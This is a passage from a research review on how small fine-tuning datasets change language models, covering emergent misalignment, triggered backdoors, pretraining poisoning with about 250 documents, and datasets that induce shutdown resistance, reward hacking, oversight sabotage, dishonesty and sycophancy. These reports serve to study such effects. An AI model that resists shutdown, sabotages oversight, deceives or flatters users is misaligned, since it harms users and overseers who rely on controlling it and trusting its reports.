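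Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model already solved about four in five MATH500 problems, so it knew a good deal of mathematics. The examples were also a poor source of correct answers, since an automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 training set as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. They suggest that the ability was already present after pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". They offer this as a hypothesis, though *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) restates it as something the 1,000 examples revealed.

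A comparison in LIMO gives better evidence. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data was weaker, particularly in mathematics and code. It reached about 60% on MATH500 and 10.0% on AIME, 47 points below the newer model. Because both models were fine-tuned on the same examples, the AIME gap has to come from the starting model.

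Pretraining is the most likely cause, but it may not be the only one. Both Qwen models had already been through Alibaba's own fine-tuning, so the 817 examples were only part of the training that separated the pretrained models from the final ones. The examples were also selected from tens of millions of problems, which took a great deal of work that a size ratio based on 817 examples leaves out.

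The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 53.3% on AIME after training on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 chip-hours. Training on their chosen 1,000 took 7 chip-hours, and the model solved only one problem fewer. Training on a random 1,000 gave 36.7%. When Ye and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of worked problems with much shorter reasoning, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. *LIMR* (2025) also reports that, in reinforcement learning, training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523.

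Fine-tuning can achieve more than it did with a thousand examples. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained a model of the same size on 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME. Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 could do as well. Part of the difference may come from the source of the solutions. Their follow-up model, s1.1, improved after they replaced the Gemini reasoning with DeepSeek's, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also describes.

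### Accuracy keeps rising with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the claim that a small number of examples takes a model as far as it will go. They fine-tuned pretrained models from the Llama and Mistral families on sets of increasing size, from 100 examples up to as many as 10,000. The tasks were mathematics, coding, following instructions, and questions that need two facts in sequence. Scores followed the curve

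P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the percentage score, D is the number of examples, and a and b are fitted separately for each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000, and 62% after the full 7,500. Performance had clearly not levelled off at a thousand.

These gains are still slow. Ten times as many examples multiply the mathematics score by 1.35 and the coding score, where b is 23.43, by only 1.10. With exponents this small and so few dataset sizes, a logarithmic curve might fit about as well, and no power law can continue past 100%. The formula doesn't include the number of pretraining tokens, but pretraining affects the score through a and b. On the same 1,000 mathematics examples, the curve for the older Llama 2 7B gives about 15%, less than a third of the newer model's score.

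Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers. Formatting mistakes had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning mistakes kept falling as the dataset grew, and they tracked the total number of errors very closely. They conclude that a model doesn't get its abilities entirely from pretraining, but they allow that it might instead be learning to apply its reasoning more effectively. Their data can't separate these explanations, because a model would improve with more examples whether it was learning a new method or learning to use a known one more reliably.

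They also tested LIMA's method of evaluation by fine-tuning one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA dataset and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers to mathematics questions, using Zhou and colleagues' judging instructions. It preferred the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the GSM8K copy's in 0.24%, yet the LIMA copy answered only 14.7% of the questions correctly, while the GSM8K copy answered 46.5% correctly. On two-fact questions GPT-4o did favour the more accurate copy, so preference isn't always misleading. But it is weak evidence about mathematical ability, so LIMA's results are good evidence about conversation and little else.

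New knowledge is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended and fine-tuned the model on a direct question and answer about each. Its score on those questions rose from 8% to 65%, though this may be memorisation. Stronger evidence is that its score on questions combining an event with a second fact rose from 12% to 37%. A copy first trained on such two-fact questions rose from 27% to 55%. The researchers take this as a sign that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new knowledge. But the two gains, 25 and 28 points, are nearly equal, so the second model's higher final score seems to come mainly from its higher starting score.

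### How much of the change is style

Another way to test the hypothesis is to let tuning change only a model's choice of words and see how much of the improvement appears. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix, W, turns those numbers into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything in the pretrained Llama 2 except W. They then adjusted W to bring the model's output probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's fully tuned version.

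This was enough to remove all the toxic and unsafe replies in the tests. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. Averaged over two model sizes, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat version's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness.

In one example, the modified model set up a shopping problem correctly and found the right cost for each item, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues argue that correct addition requires changes deeper in the network. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than chat alignment, which other work had traced largely to a narrow set of stylistic words.

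The experiment shows where in the network part of the change happens, but not how much data the change needs. Its training signal was the output of Llama 2 Chat, a model that had gone through full-scale tuning. Very few examples could still be enough to produce a change deep in the network.

### Measuring the adaptation in bits

The two sides of this dispute use "superficial" differently. Zhou and colleagues mean that few examples suffice, while Chen and colleagues mean that only the last layer changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle the matter by using the program lengths mentioned earlier to define a single measure, task complexity.

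A task T consists of a range of inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule that scores outputs. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : the score of P, run with access to θ, is at least δ }.

C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that can do the task without access to θ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small. The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task.

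The length counts everything except the model and standard software libraries. The three kinds of program convert to bits as follows:

- **Training data.** The program stores its examples by arithmetic coding, which spends about −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. N tokens with an average loss of L nats therefore take N·L/ln 2 bits. At a loss of 0.5, for example, 1,000 examples of 500 tokens come to about 360,000 bits, or 45 kilobytes.
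- **Added weights.** The program stores the numbers that fine-tuning produced, normally at 16 bits each, and the training data no longer counts.
- **A prompt.** The program stores its instructions or worked examples in the same way as training data.

A program's length also includes the script that runs it, which makes up most of the length of the shortest programs. The 4,358-bit program that brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2% on GSM8K is an extreme case. Scripts for prompt programs take about 3,700 bits, so if this was one of them, the prompt was only about 650 bits, or 80 bytes. A similar program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's English-to-French score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, from 22.6 to 34.4.

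As programs get longer, prompts stop improving scores fairly soon. The best medium-length programs fine-tuned the model on a subset of the data, and the longest stored added weights. Pretrained models needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) on GSM8K and 25 million on a test of instruction following. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K levelled off only at 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes).

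After the developers' own post-training (everything from supervised fine-tuning onwards), program length made little difference beyond 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K, for example, went from 58.4% to 82.8%. The weights now held the information that longer programs had supplied before, and putting it there took about 45 billion tokens in Olmo 3's case. The post-training data also included training material for both tests, which probably accounts for some of the drop in the program length needed.

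### What the bit counts can establish

All these lengths are upper bounds on the length of the shortest program, which no algorithm can find for every task. The small numbers are much better evidence than the large ones, because a working program of 4,358 bits shows that 4,358 bits are enough, but failing to find a short program doesn't show that none exists.

SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes is roughly the space needed to store all three billion of the model's weights at 16 bits each. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the whole GSM8K training set compresses to about 30 million bits. In principle, a program of under four megabytes could store that data, repeat the training exactly and arrive at the same weights, so the true complexity is probably far below 6.2 gigabytes.

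Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the measure to reply to Raghavendra and colleagues. They argue that a task's complexity depends on the target score, so adapting a model to reach 70% can be easy even if reaching 90% is hard. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 150 kilobytes, and much longer programs hardly improved that score. On this account, one would expect scores to rise with more data.

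They argue, against Chen and colleagues, that retraining the output layer is simply an inefficient way to adapt a model. On GSM8K with Olmo 3 7B, it produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. They see no reason why knowledge should count as already present only if a change to the last layer can bring it out. This argument addresses Chen and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't contradict their finding that some of the improvement requires changes in earlier layers.

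The new version of the hypothesis is clearer than the old one, but also harder to refute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for a short program or a high score, because they see no principled way to choose one. They also can't measure C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, so the claim that these tasks are hard to begin with is plausible but unmeasured. Program length also ignores running time. A short program could generate its own practice problems, check the answers and train the model for a month. It would count as a small adaptation even if the model acquired much of its skill during that month. This problem hardly applies to the prompt programs, which do no training and have the most striking results.

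### How few weights need to change

A dataset can be small in tokens and still alter every weight in the network. Researchers have separately asked how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta restricted the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Rz,

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, R is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short list of numbers. Training adjusts only z. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of z that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, 200 numbers were enough on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing.

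They also found that the intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on. By this measure, longer pretraining made the model easier to adapt, which is the opposite of what the argument from size implies.

LoRA made the same idea practical. For a weight matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows, it trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape, and adds that product to the original. At rank r, this adapter has r(d_in + d_out) numbers. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix, and takes up 131,072 bits at 16 bits per number. Adapters for a whole model usually have less than 1% as many weights as the model itself.

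By 2026 some adapters were far smaller. *Learning to reason in 13 parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes one that, at 16 bits per parameter, takes up 208 bits, as much as 26 characters of plain text. However large the training data, no more than 208 bits of it can end up in the model. That is far too little to hold the rules of arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill has to come from the pretrained weights. The same 208 bits, divided among the hundred news events that Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3, would leave about two bits for each event, enough to pick one answer out of four.

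## How narrow datasets change behaviour in general

In the experiments described so far, the training examples resembled the tests. Other small datasets have changed how a model behaves on requests unrelated to the examples, which is even harder to reconcile with the argument from size.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asks for a program and the assistant writes one with a security flaw, without warning the user. When they then asked the model neutral questions, it sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans, named Hitler and Stalin as inspiring historical figures, or recommended fraud or violence to make money fast. About 20% of its answers were like this, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes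 it admire Hitler*, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples.

The 20% comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that 48 questions registered in advance gave 6%, which is probably closer to the rate on an ordinary open-ended question.

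Two controls narrow down the cause. A copy of the model trained on secure code for the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did a copy trained on the insecure code after the researchers had rewritten the requests so that users asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. The second control is more informative because its replies were identical to those that had caused broad misalignment, so the number of reply tokens can't explain the different results. The difference lay in what the replies implied about their writer, who seems malicious only when the user hasn't asked for flawed code, as Marks and colleagues' persona account would predict.

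The number of unique examples also mattered. Models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment, and The Decoder attributes the effect of dataset size to the diversity of the data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 requests for advice in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. The team tested the models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious, illegal or unethical. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, and the one trained on subtly wrong health advice did so 61.5%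 of the time. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so the effect can't come only from undoing that training.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a range of models from the GPT-4o family on the same wrong advice. The models' pretraining had used between 0.001% and 100% of GPT-4o's computation. The smallest became too incoherent to judge, but among the rest, misalignment generally increased with pretraining computation. Larger pretraining runs normally use more text as well as a larger network, so the effect probably grew as the fine-tuning data became smaller relative to the pretraining data. We would expect the opposite if a dataset's influence depended on its relative size. The researchers guess that larger models generalise more from each example.

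### Twelve open models

The effect is less dependable than these results suggest. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They used LoRA and trained each model for one pass over 5,400 examples in batches of 128, or 43 gradient steps. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one that begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly lower than the secure one. This comparison controls for any damage that fine-tuning on code would do, whether or not the code was secure.

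Only two models met the standard in both runs of the experiment, which used different random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had an average gap of 3.7 points, and Qwen3-235B had an average gap of 1.1. Three other models met the standard in one run.

Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the gap correlated with the number of parameters at r = 0.67, so parameter count accounts for about 45% of the variation. Models above 200 billion parameters drive that correlation, and GPT-4o's parameter count is an outside estimate. Still, the correlation agrees with what Wang and colleagues found within a single model family, and neither result fits the idea that more pretraining protects a model from a small dataset.

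Insecure code also seems to be a weak trigger for misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced it with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) likewise reports that after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine, finance or sport, 27% to 35% of answers to prompts outside the training domain were misaligned.

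Studies report different rates of misalignment partly because they measure it differently. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the rate depends on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They built a larger test of 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and applied it to eight open models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. But models with nearly the same overall rate could behave quite differently, for example in how deceptive or abusive they had become. A model can also change in ways that a single rate doesn't show. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests, and the resulting model scored 0% on their main measure.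 Yet in scenarios where it could remove a safety check to do its task better, it sabotaged oversight 46% of the time, compared with 23% for a copy trained on honest solutions.

### Steps, learning rate and fit

Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals during its 40-odd training steps and looked for the last version whose alignment was not yet significantly worse than that of its secure counterpart. In both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, this version came at step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last such version came between steps 8 and 36 and had 93% of the skill on average, with a minimum of 75%.

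In the early-stopping experiments, each model saw every example only once, so the number of training steps and the amount of data increased together. A model had seen 1,024 examples at step 8 and 5,120 at step 40. The results therefore can't separate the effect of extra steps on the broad change from the effect of extra data.

A further test on GPT-4o did separate general misalignment from performance on the coding task. OpenAI doesn't let customers save versions partway through training, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The misalignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Both runs used the same dataset, but each step changed the weights much less at the lower rate. The number of tokens in a dataset therefore doesn't alone determine how much it changes a model's general behaviour.

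The number of training steps also varies widely between studies. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning GPT-4o for one pass with four examples per batch. A pass over 6,000 examples takes 1,500 steps, 35 times as many as Schreiber and Goldstein used for their open models. Some of those open models might have become misaligned with more steps.

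Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler view of these results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. For several open models and datasets, they compared the loss on the training examples with the harmfulness of answers to unrelated questions. Models with lower loss were usually more misaligned. They also fine-tuned on risky financial advice with various learning-rate schedules, trying to reach the same loss in different ways. On their larger question sets, no run with a loss equal to or lower than another's was less misaligned by more than about four points out of 100. Misalignment therefore seems to depend mainly on how closely the model fits the training examples, which both more steps and a higher learning rate increase.

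The variety of the examples probably also matters. Betley and colleagues got little misalignment from 500 examples, even though a model can fit that many very closely by going over them many times.

### Why a general trait can be easier to learn than a narrow rule

A model fine-tuned on insecure code could learn the narrow rule of putting flaws in code and behaving normally otherwise. It could also learn a general trait, such as a willingness to harm users, that would produce the same code. Since the training set contains only coding requests, nothing in the loss favours the narrow rule over the trait. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work by Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

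A small extension of the one-weight model used earlier shows how this could happen. Give the model two weights. The weight g controls a general trait that the network already represents strongly, and n controls a narrow feature that is active only on coding requests. The log-odds of a harmful reply are

b₁ + 3g + n on a coding request, and b₂ + 3g on any other,

where b₁ and b₂ are the starting values and the 3 reflects how strongly the network already responds to the trait. A gradient step on an insecure reply adds 3η(1 − p) to g and η(1 − p) to n, where η is the learning rate and p the probability of that reply. Because the network multiplies g by 3 again, the step raises the log-odds on coding requests by 9η(1 − p) through the trait and by only η(1 − p) through the narrow feature. Nine-tenths of the change therefore carries over to every other request.

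Suppose that harmful replies start at 1% on coding requests and at 0.01% elsewhere. Training then has the following effect:

| Rise in log-odds on coding requests | Insecure replies to coding requests | Harmful replies to other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 6.9 | 91% | 4.7% |
| 9.2 | 99% | 28% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what Schreiber and Goldstein observed. The model has nearly mastered the task before its harmful replies to ordinary questions are easy to detect, and a little more training makes them obvious. The tendency to give such replies grows from the first training step, but it takes longer to show because they were so improbable at the start.

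If real models work like this, early stopping ends training before the trait becomes visible but doesn't prevent it from forming. Some evidence supports this. Wang and colleagues identified a feature of GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. When they trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples, this "toxic persona" feature was already noticeably more active with 5% incorrect data, although measured misalignment was still zero. Schreiber and Goldstein got mixed results when they tried adversarial prompts on their early-stopped models. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than its secure counterpart.

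### How well the explanation holds up

If the model mostly learned a general trait, good examples from a different field should remove most of the broad misalignment but leave some of the coding habit. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. Its misalignment fell from 17.7% to 0.1% after 30 steps of four examples each. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered misalignment to 0.5% after 35 steps. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, as the two-weight model would predict.

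A difference in length or style between training examples could have contributed to the rapid recovery that Wang and colleagues found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The original misalignment did not depend on the difference in length.

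Wang and colleagues also tested the toxic persona feature directly. Adding it to the internal activity of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. They also found that reinforcement learning could cause misalignment. They trained a version of o3-mini using only a score that rewarded wrong answers, without showing it any written examples of bad answers. A score alone could hardly describe a whole malicious character, but it could easily select one that the model had already learned in pretraining.

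Other findings don't fit so well with a single trait. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the distance from the model's internal representation of each prompt to the average representation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20, which tends to make correlations stronger, and for the advice datasets the closer prompts were also more open-ended, but the harm clearly did not spread evenly across prompts.

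Format also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as ordinary advice, keeping the substance the same. The rewritten data caused less misalignment in every case, by 52.5% on average. Training on insecure code and training on bad medical advice also shifted the network's internal activity in unrelated directions. When the team tried to correct the medical model using the direction from the insecure-code model, the medical model became more misaligned. When they instead told a model to play an evil character, distance didn't affect how harmful its answers were. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model to an evil persona.

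That conclusion is evidence against a single trait that affects every answer equally, but not against the idea that broad solutions are easy to learn. In the two-weight model, the trait had the same strength, 3, on all requests. If its strength on some other request is s, the share of the change that carries over to that request is 3s/10, which is 90% for a strength of 3 and 30% for a strength of 1. Different datasets may also strengthen different traits. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

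A different explanation is that fine-tuning only weakens what the developer taught, so the model behaves more like the pretrained model. The Alignment Forum post takes a similar view. When its insecure-code model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it answered that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory. The post calls the model unfiltered because this answer is odd for GPT-4o but hardly malicious. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives the idea some support. The misaligned models had also lost activity in certain features, and restoring it could realign them.

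Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions, question by question. The correlation between the two versions' harmfulness scores averaged only about 0.3. If fine-tuning had simply uncovered the pretrained model's behaviour, both should have given harmful answers to the same questions. However, the internal activity that a prompt produced before fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in harmfulness afterwards. The model's state before fine-tuning therefore matters, but the content of the fine-tuning data accounts for much of the result.

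A model can also learn the narrow rule. Betley and colleagues trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. On unrelated questions, it behaved badly only when the trigger was present. A model can limit a behaviour to certain situations when its training examples show which situations those are, but the ordinary insecure-code dataset has no such examples.

### Harmless examples with unforeseen effects

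Nearly all the training data discussed so far has been recognisably bad, but in December 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that harmless facts can also have broad effects. A model trained on outdated bird names behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A writer of that period is more likely than a modern one to use each old name, so a small set of them can lead the model to write like someone from that period, as in the earlier example of the two kinds of writer.

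Only a few dozen narrow datasets were known to change a model's general behaviour until Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, sounding distressed and speaking as if in the nineteenth century. For each, a program proposed datasets of about 150 requests and replies, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them, and kept those that produced the behaviour while looking like ordinary training data. After stricter checks, 6,575 datasets remained. If each request and reply together take 300 tokens, a dataset contains about 45,000 tokens, or about one part in 200 million of a 10-trillion-token pretraining set.

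One of the datasets consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. 72% of the datasets also produced their behaviour in all five of the other models tested, which the search had never used and which had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. This suggests that the effect comes mostly from the data and not from a quirk of one network.

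People are poor at predicting these effects. Ye and colleagues showed some of the datasets to 21 machine-learning researchers, who correctly named a behaviour the data would cause 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time, but much of that score came from answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets in the test caused.

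The team selected these datasets through a search, so they show that 150 examples can have a broad effect, but not that they usually do. The behaviours often appeared at modest rates, and some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the team trained on them again.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, give a better idea of what happens when researchers aren't looking for a particular effect. They wrote 1,000 harmless requests and answers in English, translated them into eight other languages, and fine-tuned six small models for one pass on each version. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model complied with. After training on the Portuguese version, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Training it on the English version barely changed its behaviour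 in English. The smallest Qwen model mostly became less compliant, perhaps because its answers were getting worse in general. Every version had the same number of examples with the same meaning, but the models' compliance changed by different amounts and in different directions.

Human-written data can have similar effects. Zhang and colleagues built one dataset from the highest-rated answers to chemistry questions on a public forum and another from the lowest-rated answers. Both caused some broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated answers caused more.

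### Absolute number against share

A small number of documents can also change a model's behaviour when they are mixed into the pretraining data. This matters because one could object that a small dataset has more effect in fine-tuning, where the pretraining text is no longer present to counteract it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents were enough to implant an unwanted behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models needed no more of these documents than the smallest, although they had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

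In the cases the study tested, the absolute number of documents determined the outcome, even with the rest of the corpus present. A learner that pools its data would have needed more than twenty times as many documents. The study covers simple behaviours and models much smaller than today's best, so the number needed could change at larger scale.

Share does matter when the other data pulls the opposite way. Wang and colleagues kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied how many were wrong. Health advice began to cause clear misalignment when 25% of it was wrong, which is 1,500 examples against 4,500 correct ones. For code the figure was 75%. Here the correct examples answer the same kinds of request as the wrong ones, and so each pushes directly against them. Most pretraining text has no bearing on how an assistant should answer a particular request, so adding another trillion tokens of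 it would do little to counter the fine-tuning. (The design also can't fully separate number from share, since both rose together.)

### Cases in deployed models

Training has had unforeseen effects on commercial products too. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a business-skills dataset that looked ordinary and unrelated to honesty, but it emerged after release that this data had made the model more dishonest. Ye and colleagues, citing Anthropic's documentation, say the finding led to better training for the next version, Opus 4.8. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them.

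Both cases confirm that such effects survive a large developer's full training process and that its tests can miss them. They don't show whether a small dataset is enough, because the dataset sizes are undisclosed and the business-skills data may have been quite large. Developers also train commercial models on many datasets, often mixed together. To measure the effect of one dataset, a developer would have to retrain the model without it and change nothing else.

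## How much data it takes to teach something new

A few hundred examples can change a model's manner or disposition because the model already learned the alternatives during pretraining. Teaching it a new programming language or an event from last month should take more data, and several groups have tried to measure how much more. Some have fitted scaling laws, which are equations that predict a model's loss from quantities such as parameter count and dataset size. Others have counted how many times a new fact must appear in training before a model can use it.

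### What pretraining is worth in new data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained models of many sizes on Python code. Some started from random weights and others from pretraining on 24 billion characters of English. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that

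D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β.

D_F is the size of the fine-tuning set in characters, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The exponents α and β determine how fast the benefit of pretraining grows with D_F and N, and k sets its overall level. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 140 million characters. Pretraining on English was therefore worth about 470 times the Python the model saw. The formula is only a rough guide, since Hernandez and colleagues read a figure nearer 1,000 off their curves for this case. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by a factor of only 1.5, so its ratio to D_F, the amount of Python, falls by a factor of 6.6. Pretraining therefore helps most when the new dataset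 is smallest. It makes a small dataset act like a much larger one, whereas in the argument from size it dilutes the small dataset.

The benefit of pretraining on English text could have come from Python code mixed into it. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models did about as well on Python as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the pretraining data. If stray code had explained the whole effect, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the benefit must have come from the English.

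The formula holds only while Python data is scarce. With more than 100 million characters of it, the smallest models, at one million parameters, did better when trained from scratch than after pretraining. Some small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to bring a model within 1% of its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining leaves the weights unable to adapt well.

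Ossification, in which pretraining holds the model back, is weak support for the argument from size. If the argument were right, resistance should be greatest when the new dataset is tiny, but ossification appeared only when it was large, at least 1/240 the size of the pretraining text. The effect may also be partly an artefact, because Hernandez and colleagues used training settings chosen for models that start from scratch. They say that better settings might remove it and that large models might not show it.

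*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) points out that these experiments covered only transfer to Python and never varied the amount of pretraining data. The formula has no term for the size ratio, but these experiments could not have shown whether it needs one.

### Loss on a new domain

In a larger study from Apple, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) pretrained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters on web text, using roughly 100 tokens per parameter. They fine-tuned each model on 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails, court opinions and computer code, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each. They also varied how much pretraining text they mixed in, from none to 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs. The fine-tuning datasets ranged from about 1/170 to 1/330,000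 the size of the pretraining data.

A model that trains for long on a small dataset begins to memorise it, and its loss on other text from the same domain goes back up. Bethune and colleagues therefore measured every model at its lowest point. For each domain, the loss there followed

L = A / (N^α · D^β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, and A, α, β and E are fitted to the domain. E is a floor that neither a larger model nor more data removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. The predictions were off by 0.89% on average. When the team fitted the law only to models of up to 334 million parameters and sets of up to 3 million tokens, it still predicted the losses of the larger models on larger sets to within about 2%.

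Doubling the data multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−β), so the exponents show directly how much a domain gains from more data.

| New domain | β | Fall in reducible loss from doubling the data | Increase in data needed to halve it | Fall from doubling the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics problems | 0.19 | 12% | 38-fold | 4% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.17 | 11% | 59-fold | 8% |
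| arXiv papers | 0.10 | 7% | about 1,000-fold | 11% |
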